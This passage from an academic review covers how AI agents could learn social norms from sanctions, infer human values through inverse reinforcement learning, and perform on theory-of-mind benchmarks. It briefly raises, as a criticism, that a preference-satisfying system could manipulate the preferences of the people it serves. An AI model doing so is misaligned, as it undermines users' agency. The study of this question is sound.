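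This calculation doesn't refer to what anybody believes or wants, so the sanction view doesn't entail the developmental view that agents need joint attention or theory of mind. The two views still overlap, because the calculation assumes that someone has recognised the raised eyebrow as a sanction aimed at the person coming in. The second event also counts as evidence only if somebody saw it. If the lounge was empty, every hypothesis predicts no reaction, and the probabilities stay at 0.49, 0.49 and 0.03. So the newcomer needs at least some idea of what others can see, the simplest ability on Tomasello's list.

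The method comes from Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, but their learner uses different evidence, since no agent sanctions another. The learner joins three experienced agents who collect apples beside a river that slowly becomes polluted, and it has to find which of 68 possible norms they follow. It assumes that the others are pursuing rewards, and infers a norm when they act against their own interests, for example by walking past apples on someone else's land. It therefore attributes desires to them, but it avoids working out what each agent believes about the norms by assuming that they all know and share them.

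The learner found most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas systems that learn norms by trial and error need millions. But it had a considerable advantage, because the correct norms were on its list. With five norms in force, it had found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. In one case, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the others cleaned the river before it got that dirty. Sanctions would help with this kind of mistake. If someone moved when the river was that polluted and wasn't sanctioned, the learner would have a reason to drop the rule.

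### The impartial spectator

Hadfield and her co-authors want an agent that does more than count expressions of disapproval. They borrow an idea from Adam Smith, who thought that a moral person imagines a fair-minded, well-informed observer and considers how this observer would judge each action. Smith's moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody would blame them. A digital counterpart would predict how the community's institutions would classify an action and how likely punishment is, then adjust its behaviour.

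The agenda measures competence and compliance separately. An agent is competent to within ε if, across a range of communities whose rules it doesn't know at first, it falls short of an agent that knew the rules all along by at most ε. Even the best learner will fall somewhat short where the only way to discover a rule is to break it. Sanction regret measures compliance by counting how many more punishable acts an agent commits than someone who follows the community's settled pattern. If a robot dumps the laundry on the armchair when the lounge is empty, its competence is unaffected because no one will punish it, but its sanction regret goes up by one.

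Sanction regret gives developers a target, but defining it doesn't give an agent a reason to keep it low. The imagined spectator, who has no particular person's beliefs or wishes, is much like the group's point of view that Tomasello thinks children come to take at about three, so it brings the theory closer to developmental psychology than the door example does. An agent might develop this point of view by observing many sanctions, without the pointing games and shared attention through which children reach it.

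### Normative modules and digital institutions

One way to build normative competence is to add a separate "normative module" to a language model agent. Sarkar and colleagues tested one in a fruit-harvesting game in which institutions announced which ways of harvesting they approved of, but other agents might ignore them. The module used the agent's interactions with its peers to infer which institution the group treated as authoritative, then considered that institution's likely sanctions when choosing an action. Agents with the module identified the right institution faster than agents without it, and were better at disregarding one that nobody obeyed. A care robot could use the same skill where a manager has posted a notice that visitors can sit anywhere, but everyone in the lounge takes their cue from a nurse who has worked there for twenty years.

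Wynn and colleagues designed several modules for their community debate experiments. One uses theory of mind, keeping an estimate of what each member believes the norm is. Another only compares the answers the group accepted with those it rejected.

Hadfield and her co-authors also want institutions that machines can consult. Some would adapt existing ones, such as the reputation systems of online marketplaces. Others would be new "model specification institutions", in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down a community's standards, supply examples for training, and run an online service that answers agents' questions as they arise. AI companies would not choose the members of these bodies. A retailers' association could use such an institution to decide what its members' agents should do about the official's letter.

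An agent that can ask a jury learns partly from instruction, so the full position includes more than learning from sanctions. The agent still needs sanctions to learn whether people enforce what the institution announces.

### Sparse, ambiguous and unjust sanctions

A newcomer may see too few sanctions to learn from. Sarkar and colleagues note that people often sanction in private, and that the better a norm works, the fewer violations there are to punish. In NormGym, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by making at least one simulated neighbour break the norm and marking every violator with a red X, but real care homes do neither. If people in the door example sanctioned only 30% of violations, the same two events would leave the probabilities at about 0.39, 0.53 and 0.09, and the newcomer could hardly choose between the first two. Sarkar and colleagues reply that institutions can make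 up for missing sanctions by stating the classification openly. Ordinary compliance is also evidence, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner shows, but that learner inferred many false norms, which shows the danger of relying on compliance.

Sanctions can also mislead. Heyes cites experiments in which researchers used unrelated videos to put people in a good or bad mood, and the angry ones punished more. A newcomer can allow for this by raising the 0.05 in the calculation and collecting more evidence, preferably from several people, since they are unlikely to all be in a bad mood at once. But more evidence doesn't help if the true rule isn't among the newcomer's hypotheses. Perhaps the offence at the red door was going in ahead of a resident with a walking frame. Hadfield and her co-authors want agents to look for authoritative sources when they are unsure, and to learn what sanctions have in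 common across communities. That should help, but it makes learning from sanctions much more demanding than the calculation suggests.

The objection about unjust sanctions is harder to answer. Wynn and colleagues note that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule, and it can do the same for a cruel one. If the residents glare at anyone who sits with an unpopular man at lunch, a robot that learns from glares will learn not to sit with him. Hadfield and Weingast's theory explains why such an order is stable, but not whether it is good. The 2026 agenda's reply is that people should correct bad norms through institutions that are open to challenge, and that a competent agent should be able to distinguish between unintended misalignment and a deliberate departure meant to contest a norm. Hadfield and her co-authors doubt that it is feasible or desirable to build agents that are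 better members of a democracy than people are, because this would displace the human process of deciding what the norms should be.

That reply is most convincing when the people a norm harms have a say in the institution, but the man eating alone may have none. The robot would sit with him anyway only if it had some commitment to his welfare that it did not learn from the other residents' sanctions.

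## Inferring human values from behaviour

The man who eats alone may never complain, so the robot can't learn from sanctions that he is unhappy, but it might infer this from his behaviour. If he sits near other people every day and leaves his food when they move away, he probably wants company. Value learning is the attempt to make such inferences systematically. It seems to need a model of human minds, because what people do depends on their beliefs and how well they plan, as well as on what they want.

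*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. A system that ignores Ben's beliefs will order him more anchovies, but one that accounts for them can infer that he made a mistake if it already has evidence that he hates anchovies.

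### The usual choice rule

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain people's behaviour. Learning a reward is more useful than copying people when a robot has to do better than they do or work somewhere new. For example, residents may carry their trays to the kitchen the long way round to avoid a step. A robot that has inferred that they want the trays in the kitchen can use the step instead of copying the detour.

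People don't always choose what is best for them, so most methods assume only that they choose better actions more often:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and carrying on from there. β, the rationality parameter, measures how closely the person's choices follow Q. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is very large, they almost always choose the best action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this rule, called Boltzmann rationality, as the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning.

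With two options, the rule implies that β(Q_A − Q_B) = ln(P(A)/P(B)). If a resident chooses the garden over the lounge on 73% of afternoons, then β times the difference in value is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

| If β is | the garden's value minus the lounge's is about | so the resident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | prefers the garden |
| 2 | +0.5 | prefers the garden |
| −1 | −1 | prefers the lounge but tends to choose wrongly |

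This is an identifiability problem, because the data determine the product of two quantities but not either one alone. Watching the resident for another year would make the 73% figure more precise but would not separate the two quantities.

The difference between the first two rows is harmless if β is the same for all her choices, because doubling every reward doesn't change their order. But if she chooses carefully in the morning and absent-mindedly in the evening, the same 73% can reflect a weak preference in the morning and a strong one in the evening. The last row is more serious, because a robot that accepted it would take her to the lounge every afternoon to correct her supposed mistake.

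### Why more observation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem remains even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors, and turns R into a policy π, which specifies the person's action in each situation. The observer knows π and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Such a pair exists for every reward function, because a planner can output π whatever R is. The resident's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving gardens, hating them, or caring only about stamps.

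When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each explanation, and found that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, the person gets a reward for doing whatever they do.

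Every sensible pair (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite preferences and pursues them in exactly the wrong way. Given any reward, −p acts as p would if given the negative of that reward, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The program for the mirror image adds little more than two minus signs, so it is about as long as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to specify every human bias. One such bias appeared in an experiment where the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the mirror-image explanation is enough to cause trouble, because a machine that accepted it would work against everything people want.

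None of this makes human values unknowable. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which do not come from observation alone. Designers can build such assumptions into a machine, such as the very simple one that β is positive.

### What psychology can add

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a richer assumption, called resource rationality: people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. A resident who goes to the garden out of habit saves herself the effort of deciding every afternoon. A learner that assumes this can infer goals from failed plans and give more weight to choices people have thought about longer. It also has grounds to reject the mirror image, since nobody would spend scarce effort on reliably getting what they don't want. Armstrong and Mindermann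 think the general idea could help in theory but would be extremely difficult to carry out.

How a person reached a decision can also be evidence of what they value. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win, since he has been betting as if his hand were even better. Either motive would lead her to call. We would conclude that she wanted the money if we could see that she had estimated her chances from the cards, and that she wanted Bob to win if she had judged them from his confident manner. But to read this from her brain, we would have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. Armstrong later proposed a related research agenda. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, it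 starts from simple comparisons between two options and ties each comparison to the mental model the person was using at the time.

Whether these assumptions amount to theory of mind depends on how broadly the term is defined. Inverse reinforcement learning attributes something like desires to people and predicts their actions from those desires, so by definition it has part of theory of mind. The simplest versions leave out false beliefs, so they would misinterpret Ben's behaviour. A version that also represents what Ben thinks is in the can has full theory of mind, because it attributes both beliefs and desires to him.

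But designers can write these assumptions down as equations, so the machine doesn't have to acquire them through joint attention or imitation, as Tomasello thinks children do. A language model might also learn them from text, where people often explain why others acted as they did. This still requires assuming that people are usually right about one another's motives, but that is a fairly modest assumption. Value learning is therefore a good reason to give a machine a model of people's beliefs and limitations, but a much weaker reason to give it the rest of a child's social abilities.

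### Learning altruism from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could learn a cultural group's altruism by inverse reinforcement learning. They recruited 300 adults in the United States online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research on collectivism, they expected the Latino participants to share more.

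The participants played a version of Overcooked, the game Carroll and colleagues had used, in which each cook had a separate kitchen and score. Participants started in the left kitchen, where the walk to the onions was shorter than in the right one. They didn't know that the other cook was a program. It called for help whenever it passed a bridge between the kitchens empty-handed. A participant could leave an onion on the bridge, but this took time out of a 60-second round in which each soup earned 10 points for the cook who made it.

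In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but smaller than the variation within each group (standard deviations 0.28 and 0.21). In the second round, participants moved to the harder side, and the program helped a randomly chosen half of them. In the third round, participants returned to the left. Those who had received help shared significantly more than in the first round, and the others shared about as much as before. The difference between the cultural groups was no longer significant in the third round.

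Oliveira and colleagues trained the agents on 2,958 stretches of play from the first round, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it down. Only 476 ended with the participant sharing the onion. One agent learned from the Latino participants' play and another from the White participants'. To show the extremes, a third learned only from stretches that ended in sharing, and a fourth only from those that didn't.

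A neural network assigned a reward to each moment of the game, based on 18 numbers describing things like the agent's position and whether an onion lay on the bridge. Each round of training found the behaviour that would earn the most reward, compared how often this behaviour and the participants' play led to each situation, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference.

Both agents learned to value onions in their own pot. The agent trained on Latino participants placed a higher value on an onion on the bridge, and on the other cook holding one, than the agent trained on White participants did. It also valued sharing more relative to cooking, and this remained true in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

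The researchers then gave the agents a different task. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent, while both had unpredictable expenses. Every agent received a reward of 1 for having money and a penalty for running out. It also received a reward when the other agent had money, equal to the value it had learned for the other cook holding an onion. This value was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 for the one trained on White participants. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often.

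Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that a company could use this approach to fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. The donation task only weakly supports that plan. The researchers decided by hand that an onion in the other cook's hands corresponded to money in the other agent's account, and they copied the numbers across. An agent that gets a reward of 0.27 when another agent has money will tend to give more than one that gets 0.08. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents behaved as either group would have. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that Maasai men played an economic game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

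The study also can't show much about culture in general, because it covers one behaviour in two broad groups within one country. Participants received a flat payment, so giving away an onion lost them no money. Women made up 78% of the White participants, compared with 52% of the Latino participants. A supplement by Oliveira and colleagues reports that men shared more than women, an effect twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. The Latino participants still shared significantly more, but the agents learned from each group's play as a whole, so some of the difference they learned may reflect gender rather than culture.

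An average rate of sharing also doesn't explain why people shared. Some participants may have wanted the other cook to do well, and others may have felt that it would be rude to ignore a call for help. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a method that estimates each cook's own rewards separately from the weight the cook gives to a partner's rewards. Designers can then set an AI partner to any level of altruism. With a rival method, raising that level did not help the partner and sometimes made things worse. The paper's method would still count politeness as altruism if both led people to share onions in the same way.

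The agents learned all this without theory of mind, since their 18 numbers included nothing about what the other cook believed or intended. But the researchers chose those numbers, and by including whether the other cook had an onion, they had already decided for the agents which facts about another person might matter.

### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect reading of people's behaviour would not reveal all their values, because people care about many things they never get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. He has never run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values not having one there. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, feels the same.

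His solution is to infer values from other values. A woman called Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine helps, so she values being vaccinated. We can reason in either direction, from her fear of flu to the vaccination or from the vaccination to her fear of flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. If she doesn't value the vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is −10 − (−30) = 20. If she believed she was already immune, it would be 0. An ordinary utility function could record the 20 but not the reason for it, so a system using one couldn't work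 out that Miriam would stop wanting the vaccine once she was immune.

De Font-Reaulx argues, without testing the claim experimentally, that statistical prediction can't replace this kind of reasoning, because many situations are too personal to have precedents and some catastrophes have never happened. But the scorpion example is a poor test, since a system could predict the cousin's attitude from knowing only that most people dislike scorpions. A harder case would be a man who believes that scorpion stings cure his arthritis. A prediction based on what most people want would then be wrong, but a model of his beliefs would give the right answer. A language model that had learned from text how beliefs and wants combine might also get it right, so the success of de Font-Reaulx's method wouldn't show that statistical learning must fail.

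The formula also doesn't determine r(o), which has to be found in some other way. De Font-Reaulx denies that human values are irreducibly complex, but it isn't obvious which more basic values would predict two of his examples, wanting Liverpool to score and wanting tigers to survive. The method is most convincing for safety and health, where people's basic values are similar and the causes are well known. For example, a robot that has never seen a resident in a fire could infer that she would want to get out.

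It does much worse with the armchair. A visitor gains nothing material by leaving the chair empty, so the robot can't derive this behaviour from her comfort or health. The robot could derive it from her wish to avoid disapproval, but only if it already knew that people disapprove of sitting there. Miriam's vaccination may not be evidence of what she fears either. If she works in a care home where everyone expects staff to be vaccinated, she may have gone along with them without worrying about the flu.

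### A taste for black and a rule about funerals

Black clothes at a funeral raise the same difficulty. Suppose a woman wears black to 95% of the funerals she attends. With β at 1, black is worth about 3 more to her there than another colour, since ln(0.95/0.05) is about 2.9. This value is the sum of her liking for black, t, and the disapproval she avoids by wearing it, s, so t + s = 3. If t is 3 and s is 0, she will also wear black to 95% of birthday parties. If t is −1 and s is 4, she dislikes black and will wear it to only 27% of parties where nobody expects it. A learner that models only preferences will assume that s is 0, so it may buy her a black dress for her birthday even if she dislikes black.

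More data can correct this mistake. After seeing her at a few parties, the learner could conclude that she likes black at funerals and other colours elsewhere, and it would then predict her clothes quite well. But it would still be wrong about everything else that follows from the norm. The norm also applies to her neighbour and to a cousin who has just arrived from abroad, and her taste is little evidence of what they will wear. If the family asks everyone to come in bright colours, the whole congregation will switch at once, though nobody's taste has changed. And if the robot is to attend, her liking for black gives it no reason to cover its own yellow casing.

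A learner with the concept of a norm can look for evidence that separates t from s. It can check whether people who otherwise dress very differently all wear black, whether they do so when it is inconvenient, and whether anyone reproaches a guest in yellow. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner similarly looked for norms behind actions that went against an agent's own interests. Its designers gave it the idea that a norm could be among the causes of behaviour.

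Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a norm can become part of what a person values, so taste and compliance aren't always separate. A mourner who wears black out of respect would still have a reason to wear it in an empty church, so s would not fall to zero there.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if a machine could recover people's preferences perfectly, satisfying them would be the wrong aim for a general-purpose assistant. They call the opposing view preferentism, and it seems to be widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

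Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. A ranking of options doesn't contain those reasons, so it is a poor guide to new situations. Rankings can also be incomplete. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. And preferences change, sometimes because people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system that aims to satisfy preferences could do so by changing them, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfaction alone can't distinguish a system that does this from one that respects people's agency.

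They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate. A good assistant would leave hard choices to the user, avoid manipulation, and refuse to harm others. In their view, current training methods already work partly like this, because raters asked which answer is more helpful or less harmful apply a standard rather than report what they would personally enjoy.

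A defender of preferences can reply that this criticism assumes too simple a version of the view. Preferences can include wishes about other people and about norms, and a system can aim at what people would want if they were better informed. The woman at the funeral would then prefer to follow the custom, so a robot that satisfied her preference would respect the custom too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept these refinements as partial solutions, but object that such a model doesn't show whether a norm has shaped someone's preferences in an acceptable way. Their own proposal faces a similar question, however, because the same norms have shaped the preferences of the people who negotiate a role's standards.

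The reply shows that preferences are still indispensable as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant must learn what each user wants, and they suggest giving it a structured model of human decision-making as its theory of mind, though they allow that this may be unnecessary. The reply is less successful at showing that an AI should aim to satisfy preferences. A good carer doesn't leave someone to eat alone every day, whatever the other residents would prefer, so a robot held to that standard would have a reason to join the man at his table. It would still have to find out whether he wanted its company, and the standard would protect him only if the people who set it had not left him out.

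## Tests of social cognition in AI systems

A robot that sits down beside a man who eats alone has to notice whether he welcomes the company. It would help if the robot also knew what he is looking at, what he is trying to do and what he thinks is going on. Researchers have tested for several of these abilities, first in small agents that learned everything by trial and error, and then in language models, which nobody designed to have them.

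### A scripted partner and a hidden apple

Kovač and colleagues built the SocialAI School, a collection of simple computer worlds based on experiments with children. Each world is a room made of squares, where the agent earns a reward for eating an apple, and a larger one if it gets there sooner. For example, the apple may be inside one of two boxes, and opening the wrong box locks both. Only the agent's partner, which follows a fixed script, can show it which box is right. In most of the worlds, the partner helps only after the agent has made eye contact, meaning the two face each other along the same row or column. The agent sees the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it, including where the partner is looking and pointing.

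The pointing test was modelled on the experiment in which 14-month-olds found a toy in one of two boxes. Reinforcement learning agents practised with five kinds of object, such as boxes and levers, while a partner pointed to the right one. They also practised opening a single door with no partner in the room. Then they faced two doors, with the partner pointing to one of them, so they only had to combine two skills they already had. They succeeded 95.2% of the time on the problems they had practised and 45.2% on the doors, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing. The agents seem to have learned what to do when the partner points at a box or a lever, without learning what pointing means. Agents that received verbal hints instead of pointing failed in the same way.

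Another experiment tested role reversal, which children manage and chimpanzees apparently don't. One player pushes a marble across the room, and the other pushes it on into a machine that produces an apple for each of them. Some agents learned the second role with a partner, and others learned it alone, with the marble already in place. Both groups then had to learn the first role. The agents that had worked with a partner were slightly slower, probably because they had got used to waiting. Practice in both roles of six other joint tasks removed this handicap but gave them no advantage, so they had learned nothing useful about the partner's role from playing their own.

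Scaffolding worked better. In the hardest task, the agent had to make eye contact, say "Help, please", and then use calls of "Cold", "Medium", "Warm" and "Hot" to find the right object. Agents trained only on this task never mastered it, but agents that started with a mixture of easier and harder versions did. They learned fastest when the partner fetched the apple for them in the easiest versions. As Bruner would have expected, the help made the difference, since the learning method was the same in every case.

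The agents also failed to ignore misleading cues that the partner gave outside joint attention, and they couldn't learn to use a completely new object by watching the partner use it. They only partly learned to eat the apple when the partner wasn't looking. These are limits of a standard learning method with a narrow range of practice. The Cultural General Intelligence Team's agents, which trained in a far more varied world, did learn from demonstrations.

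Kovač and colleagues also described some of the rooms in words and let six language models choose the moves. The partner named the colour of the box with the apple, and the prompt included five worked examples. GPT-4 found the apple in 75% of 20 rooms, and no other model exceeded 25%. When the worked examples involved other objects, such as doors and levers, GPT-4's success rate fell to 55%. Kovač and colleagues took this to mean that GPT-4 was guessing, but a drop from 15 successes to 11 could easily be chance.

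### False-belief stories

Most tests of social cognition in language models have used the false-belief task, in which a character doesn't see an object being moved. Most three-year-olds fail it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the early dispute over how well models do on such tasks. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new tasks so that models couldn't have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman showed that such successes could be fragile. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still tended to say that the person believed it contained chocolate, although the person could now see the popcorn.

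These models are several generations old, but the same doubt applies to the successes of newer models. Stories like these are common in training text, so a model could learn that the character is usually wrong without working out what the character has seen. GPT-4o's accuracy later fell to 9% on difficult versions of such stories found by a search program. But adults also fail some altered versions, so a failure doesn't prove that a model was only repeating a pattern.

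To find out how much prediction of text can teach by itself, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models whose weights are public. Each of 192 short passages ended with a sentence like "John thinks the book is in the ...". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places, using

log p(old place) − log p(new place)

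The figure should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. It shifted reliably in the right direction in 14 of the 41 models. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people who read the same passages. The average model was right 56.4% of the time, not much better than chance.

One of the best performers was a version of OLMo 2 trained only to predict text. Larger models generally did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. All the models in the main comparison were small by current standards, so 74.5% is better read as a minimum for what text can teach than as a maximum.

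### Beliefs, photographs and Python

A correct answer on a theory of mind test doesn't show how the model arrived at it. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes small models that became very accurate at these tests through reinforcement learning while their written reasoning became shorter and less meaningful. To find out how a model reaches its answers, researchers have to examine its internal computations.

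In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) mainly studied a model called Qwen2.5-14B. It has 1,920 attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. The researchers ran the model on two stories that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice saw an object being moved. They then copied the output of a single head from one run into the other and measured how far the answer shifted. One group of heads, in the middle of the network, responded to whether Alice's belief still matched the world. Another group, later in the network, retrieved the answer.

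The researchers repeated the procedure with stories about a photograph taken before the object moved, and with Python code in which one variable keeps a copy of a list that later changes. Largely the same middle heads affected the model's answers in all three cases. The pattern of their effects on the belief stories correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. Adding activity measured on the photograph stories to a run on a belief story pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more strongly than adding activity from the belief stories did.

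A memorised story about a girl and a marble would not help with Python, so this is good evidence that the model does more than recall the story. It seems to work out whether a record is out of date, treating a belief as one kind of record. People may do this differently, since part of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues allow that the model may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs. In a care home, a general mechanism would be enough to predict that a resident will look for her glasses where she left them, but it might not be enough to predict that she will be frightened when they aren't there.

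### Answering a question and acting on the answer

Suppose a doctor changes a resident's dose in the afternoon. Asked whether the night nurse knows, a robot might correctly answer that she doesn't, and yet go to its charging station without telling her. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them functional theory of mind. They measure the second by regret:

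regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward it would have got with the best possible response to this particular partner.

In one test, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point and a loss cost 1. Regret, the gap between the best possible score and the player's score, would be 0 per round for a player who always countered the move and about 1 for one who played at random. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was still 0.97 per round. It would have been 0.05 if the model had acted on its own predictions.

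The newer Llama 3 played better, but even when the researchers told it what the opponent was about to do, its regret was 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple learning program that had to discover the opponent's habit. A smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason step by step, had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted the opponent's move correctly just 63.7% of the time. So a model can be better at predicting an opponent's moves than at responding to them, or the reverse.

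*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by presenting the same problems as questions and as tasks that require action. In the action version, a model might have to move objects and send people in and out of rooms to make Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is somewhere else. In the question version, the model reads a story in which this happens and answers questions about who believes what. The table gives the results for the 440 problems that involved a false belief, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

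| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |

GPT-5 scored slightly below the other three strong models on the question version, but far above them on the action version. It also outperformed the human participants on the action version, although its success varied more across settings than the humans' did. It solved 74 problems by acting that it got wrong as questions.

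However, acting also requires planning, because a model has to bring about all the beliefs at once, while it can answer the questions one by one. The weaker scores may therefore come from poor planning rather than a failure to use what the model knows about people's beliefs.

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude that explanation in *EnactToM*. Their agents share a simulated house, but each can enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages. The researchers kept a task only if the agents could complete it when given all the private information. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro, completed any task on all three attempts. Single attempts succeeded about 5% of the time on average, while the models answered questions about one another's knowledge correctly 45% of the time. The researchers examined 40 failures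 and traced 37 to mishandling of who knew what. In one, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the teammates who needed to know.

The result is less damning than it sounds, because the program that wrote the harder tasks worked mostly from examples that GPT-5.4 and two other models had already failed. The low success at acting was partly due to this selection, and nobody selected the questions for difficulty in the same way. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Flash succeeded on 42.5% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. These figures confirm that question scores are a poor guide to conduct, but they don't show that models always do worse at acting than at answering questions.

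### Taking a partner's perspective

Perspective taking requires a model to keep what it knows apart from what its partner knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which two language-model players try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each plays a person with a particular job. Suppose one is a cook, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "herbs" is the natural choice. If only the cook knows the other's job, both should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's job, "time" is the safest choice.

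Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected in nearly every game of the first two kinds. It struggled with the third kind unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. Most of the other 13 models, which were generally much smaller, coordinated on the expected word in only 20–30% of games where one player knew more than the other. Usually the informed player failed to account for its partner's lack of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to write the word lists, so the lists' associations between jobs and words would match its own.

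Reading intentions is harder to test, because a player can often do well without it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had models play an employee who decides each day whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that predicted how the employee would adapt. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less. These three improved greatly when they first had to predict the employer's choice, and their move then followed from the prediction, with GPT-4.1 reaching the human level.

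DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse than chance, so their gains are weak evidence that the prompt made them think about the employer's intentions. Without the prompt, DeepSeek had shirked on almost every round. It probably gained mainly by becoming less predictable, which it could do without understanding the employer.

A second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, gives better evidence. Players faced three opponents, which reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead about the player. GPT-5 outscored people against all three. It did better against more sophisticated opponents, while people did worse, and its moves were consistent with reasoning one step further than each opponent. People had only three seconds to choose and might have done better with more time, but GPT-5's success still depended on adjusting to how each opponent reasoned.

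Language models' abilities seem uneven. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) mentions an evaluation of 22 models, including GPT-5.1, that found persistent weaknesses in particular areas. Slater and colleagues point out that their test covers beliefs but not desires, intentions or feelings. None of these recent tests measures joint attention or imitation, two of the abilities that the SocialAI School's agents failed to acquire.

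### Whether designers have to build these abilities in

Language models have no component designed to model other people's minds, yet some can track what a character or partner knows. The developmental thesis may therefore be right that an agent needs social cognition, but wrong if it implies that designers must build it in. An agent must consider what its teammates know to complete the tasks in EnactToM reliably, but it may be able to learn this skill from text.

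Text alone may not be enough, however. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did well on Slater and colleagues' questions, so a difference in what they know about beliefs probably does not explain why GPT-5 acted so much better. Slater and colleagues suggest that models trained to act as agents may handle problems better when the problems require action. The reasoning model in Riemer and colleagues' experiment had also been trained on more than text prediction, and it was much better at playing than at predicting. If such training supplies what text lacks, a defender of the developmental view could say that practice at acting is closer than reading to what Bruner described. But this would support giving models experience rather than designing a special faculty.

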